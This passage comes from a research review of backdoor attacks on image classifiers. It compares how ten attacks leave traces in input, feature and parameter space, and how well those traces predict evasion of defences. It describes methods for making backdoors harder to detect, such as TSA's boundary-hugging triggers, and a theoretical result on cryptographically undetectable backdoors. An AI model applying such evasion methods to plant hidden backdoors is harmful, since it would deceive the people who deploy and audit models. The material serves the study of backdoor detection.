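The broadest test of the argument is an October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues, a group that includes two of Grond's designers. They compared ten attacks on four datasets, taking measurements in input space, feature space and parameter space. The input-space measures compare clean and triggered images, the feature-space measures compare the latent representations of those images, and the parameter-space measures test for channels closely tied to the backdoor. They call a measurable difference in any of these spaces a footprint.

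The main comparison used 76 ResNet18 configurations. On each dataset, the researchers tested nine attacks at two poisoning rates each, plus one model for DFBA, which needs no poisoned data. They ranked the configurations by each measure and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order.

| Measures compared | Average within datasets | All datasets pooled | 95% interval for pooled result |
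|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

A trigger's visibility therefore barely predicts how well it is hidden in the latent representation. Less visible triggers tended to leave a slightly larger footprint in the parameters, but the interval includes zero. The intervals are wide because the researchers resampled whole attacks, and there were only ten. They did this because configurations of the same attack are not independent.

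These results support the study's main conclusion, that measurements in one space cannot replace those in another. On average, pooled correlations were 0.50 higher within spaces than between them (interval 0.28 to 0.62). The gap shrank to 0.35 without three measures that partly duplicate others, but its interval still excluded zero.

The trade-off is much stronger between total pixel change ($L_1$) and TUP. Attacks with a smaller $L_1$ tended to have a higher TUP, with a 95% interval of −0.80 to −0.47 for the correlation. TUP divides a channel's response to the trigger in the backdoored model by its response in a clean model, then multiplies the result by the channel's UCLC. The division may create part of this relationship. Suppose a successful backdoor changes a channel by 10 whether the trigger is faint or bold. If the faint trigger changes the same channel in a clean model by 1 and the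 bold one by 5, the ratios are 10 and 2. The model is more sensitive to the faint trigger, but the change inside the backdoored model is the same size. This result supports the second premise more than the third.

Individual attacks do not follow a simple trade-off either. The next table gives each attack's average position within a dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
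|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

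BppAttack changed the image much less than BadNets did, but its effects in the other two spaces were almost the same size. DFST was conspicuous in both the image and the latent representation. The averages also do little to support the observation that invisible triggers are more noticeable in the latent representation, since WaNet ranked below both BadNets and Blend there, and BppAttack ranked between them.

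A different attack had the smallest footprint in each of the three spaces: BppAttack in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. The same three attacks came first when the researchers removed the 15 configurations with success rates below 60%, and when they removed the 25 below 80%. The 80% cutoff left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one configuration each, so the researchers trained each of these two configurations 14 more times. All 15 Grond models had a lower UCLC than any of 28 models made with four other attacks.

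The trade-off between attack success and internal footprint was clearer. In input space, BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest footprints and success rates close to 100%. In feature and parameter space, the attacks with the smallest footprints succeeded less often. The Adap-Patch model with the smallest footprint in feature space had a success rate of 41.6%, and the two Grond models with the smallest footprints in parameter space reached 76.6% and 92.9%. A backdoor that works reliably seems to leave some trace inside the model, whether or not its trigger is visible.

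The study cannot show that making a trigger more transparent leaves the backdoor more exposed inside the model. Its attacks also differ in the trigger's shape, the labels of the poisoned images and what the attacker controls, and the correlations between input space and the other two spaces are weak. A direct test would vary only the transparency of one trigger and measure the traces the backdoor leaves inside models with similar attack success rates. Pang and colleagues varied transparency for eight attacks, but reported its effect on attack success, not on these traces.

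### Measuring a trace without the trigger

The main objection to the fourth premise is that a defender usually does not know the trigger, whereas researchers who study a backdoor do. Of the measures in the study by Tajalli and colleagues, only UCLC can be calculated from the weights alone. The others require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, and TUP also requires a clean model trained on the same data.

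UCLC was also one of the least stable measures. When the researchers retrained four attacks with different random seeds, it typically varied by about 17%, and the attacks' ranking in one run was almost unrelated to their ranking in another (the average rank correlation was −0.07). Grond's low values were consistent, but a defender could look for unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond's UCLC was 3.60, compared with 6.09 for a clean model.

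Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to check whether footprints matter in practice. They looked for links between small footprints and success at evading each defence. They adjusted for the dataset and for the attack's success rate before the defence, since a weak backdoor is easier to remove.

Which measures were most informative about a defence depended on how the defence worked. Input-space measures were most informative about defences that reconstruct a trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, feature-space measures about those that search for poisoned samples, such as SPECTRE, and parameter-space measures about pruning and repair. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences. A trigger that gets past one defence may therefore still leave a trace that another can use.

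### Backdoor distance

In Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, the researchers look for a more general measure of how detectable a backdoor is. They compare the task of a clean model with that of a backdoored one, where a task is the combination of images and labels that the model is meant to learn. Their backdoor distance is

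$$d=\sup_h\left[\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\,h(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{backdoor}}\,h(x,y)\right]$$

Here $h$ gives each image $x$ and label $y$ a score between 0 and 1, and $\sup_h$ means the largest difference in average score over all choices of $h$. The distance ranges from 0, when the tasks are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

For a fixed poisoning rate, the distance lies within the range

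$$S\beta P\le d\le\beta P$$

where $P$ is the probability that an ordinary image is one the backdoor is meant to affect, $\beta$ increases with the poisoning rate, and $S$ measures how differently the two models respond to triggered images. Making the trigger smaller can move the distance within this range, but cannot take it below the lower limit. If $S=0.95$, the smallest possible distance is 95% of the largest, so a fainter trigger hardly helps. If $S=0.3$, the attacker has much more room to reduce it.

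To lower $S$, the attacker can choose triggers that bring images close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose a clean model assigns a cat image with the trigger a 55% probability of being a cat and 45% of being a dog. A backdoored model only has to reverse these probabilities to change the answer. Tang and colleagues' TSA attack works this way and requires the attacker to control training.

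The table compares TSA with BadNets and Wasserstein Backdoor, which brings clean and triggered latent representations closer together. The distance is divided by $\beta P$. The last two columns show how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poisoned data.

| Attack | Trigger size ($L_2$) | Distance at β = 0.1 | Success at β = 0.1 | Success at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
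| BadNets | 2.37 | 0.98 | 99.97% | 38.85% |
| Wasserstein Backdoor | 2.86 | 0.67 | 83.38% | 7.69% |
| TSA | 3.13 | 0.37 | 99.85% | 79.07% |

The attack with the largest pixel change had the smallest backdoor distance, so a small $L_2$ does not reliably indicate that a backdoor is hard to detect. TSA was also hard to detect in practice. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering distinguished TSA models from clean ones with 55.25% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy for BadNets was 98%.

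Tang and colleagues tested six attacks against six detectors on four datasets and measured detectability by the best detector's accuracy. The correlation between detectability and backdoor distance was about 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the results form three groups. Four attacks had distances close to 1, Wasserstein Backdoor was around 0.65 and TSA was below 0.42. However, when they varied the distance within TSA alone, using nine settings on CIFAR-10 and two detectors, the correlation was again about 0.98.

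They also proved that a small distance limits the difference a detector can find in the model's outputs, and in its latent representations if the representations follow normal distributions with the same spread. Their result for the weights is weaker because it gives only a minimum difference between clean and backdoored weights, so a small distance allows the weights to be similar but does not guarantee it. All three results assume well-trained models and a poisoning rate chosen to make the distance as small as possible.

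A backdoor that keeps triggered images close to the decision boundary can still be detectable through the model's low confidence in those images. A defender could reject every uncertain prediction, but would also reject some correct ones. When Tang and colleagues rejected MNIST predictions with confidence below 80%, clean accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.61%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

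*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents the strongest theoretical objection to the idea that a defender can measure the trace a backdoor leaves. According to Tang and colleagues, it shows that an attacker can backdoor a random feature network so that no efficient method can detect the backdoor. Such a network transforms its input using fixed random features, and training adjusts only the weights on those features.

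The proof shows that a method that could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a defender cannot find the difference between the backdoored model and a clean one in a reasonable amount of time, even though a difference exists.

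This result does not directly apply to the image classifiers in the experiments. Tang and colleagues point out that a random feature network cannot learn even a single ReLU neuron, a basic unit of modern networks, unless its size grows exponentially with the number of input values. ResNet18 learns its own features, so the proof does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in it equally well.
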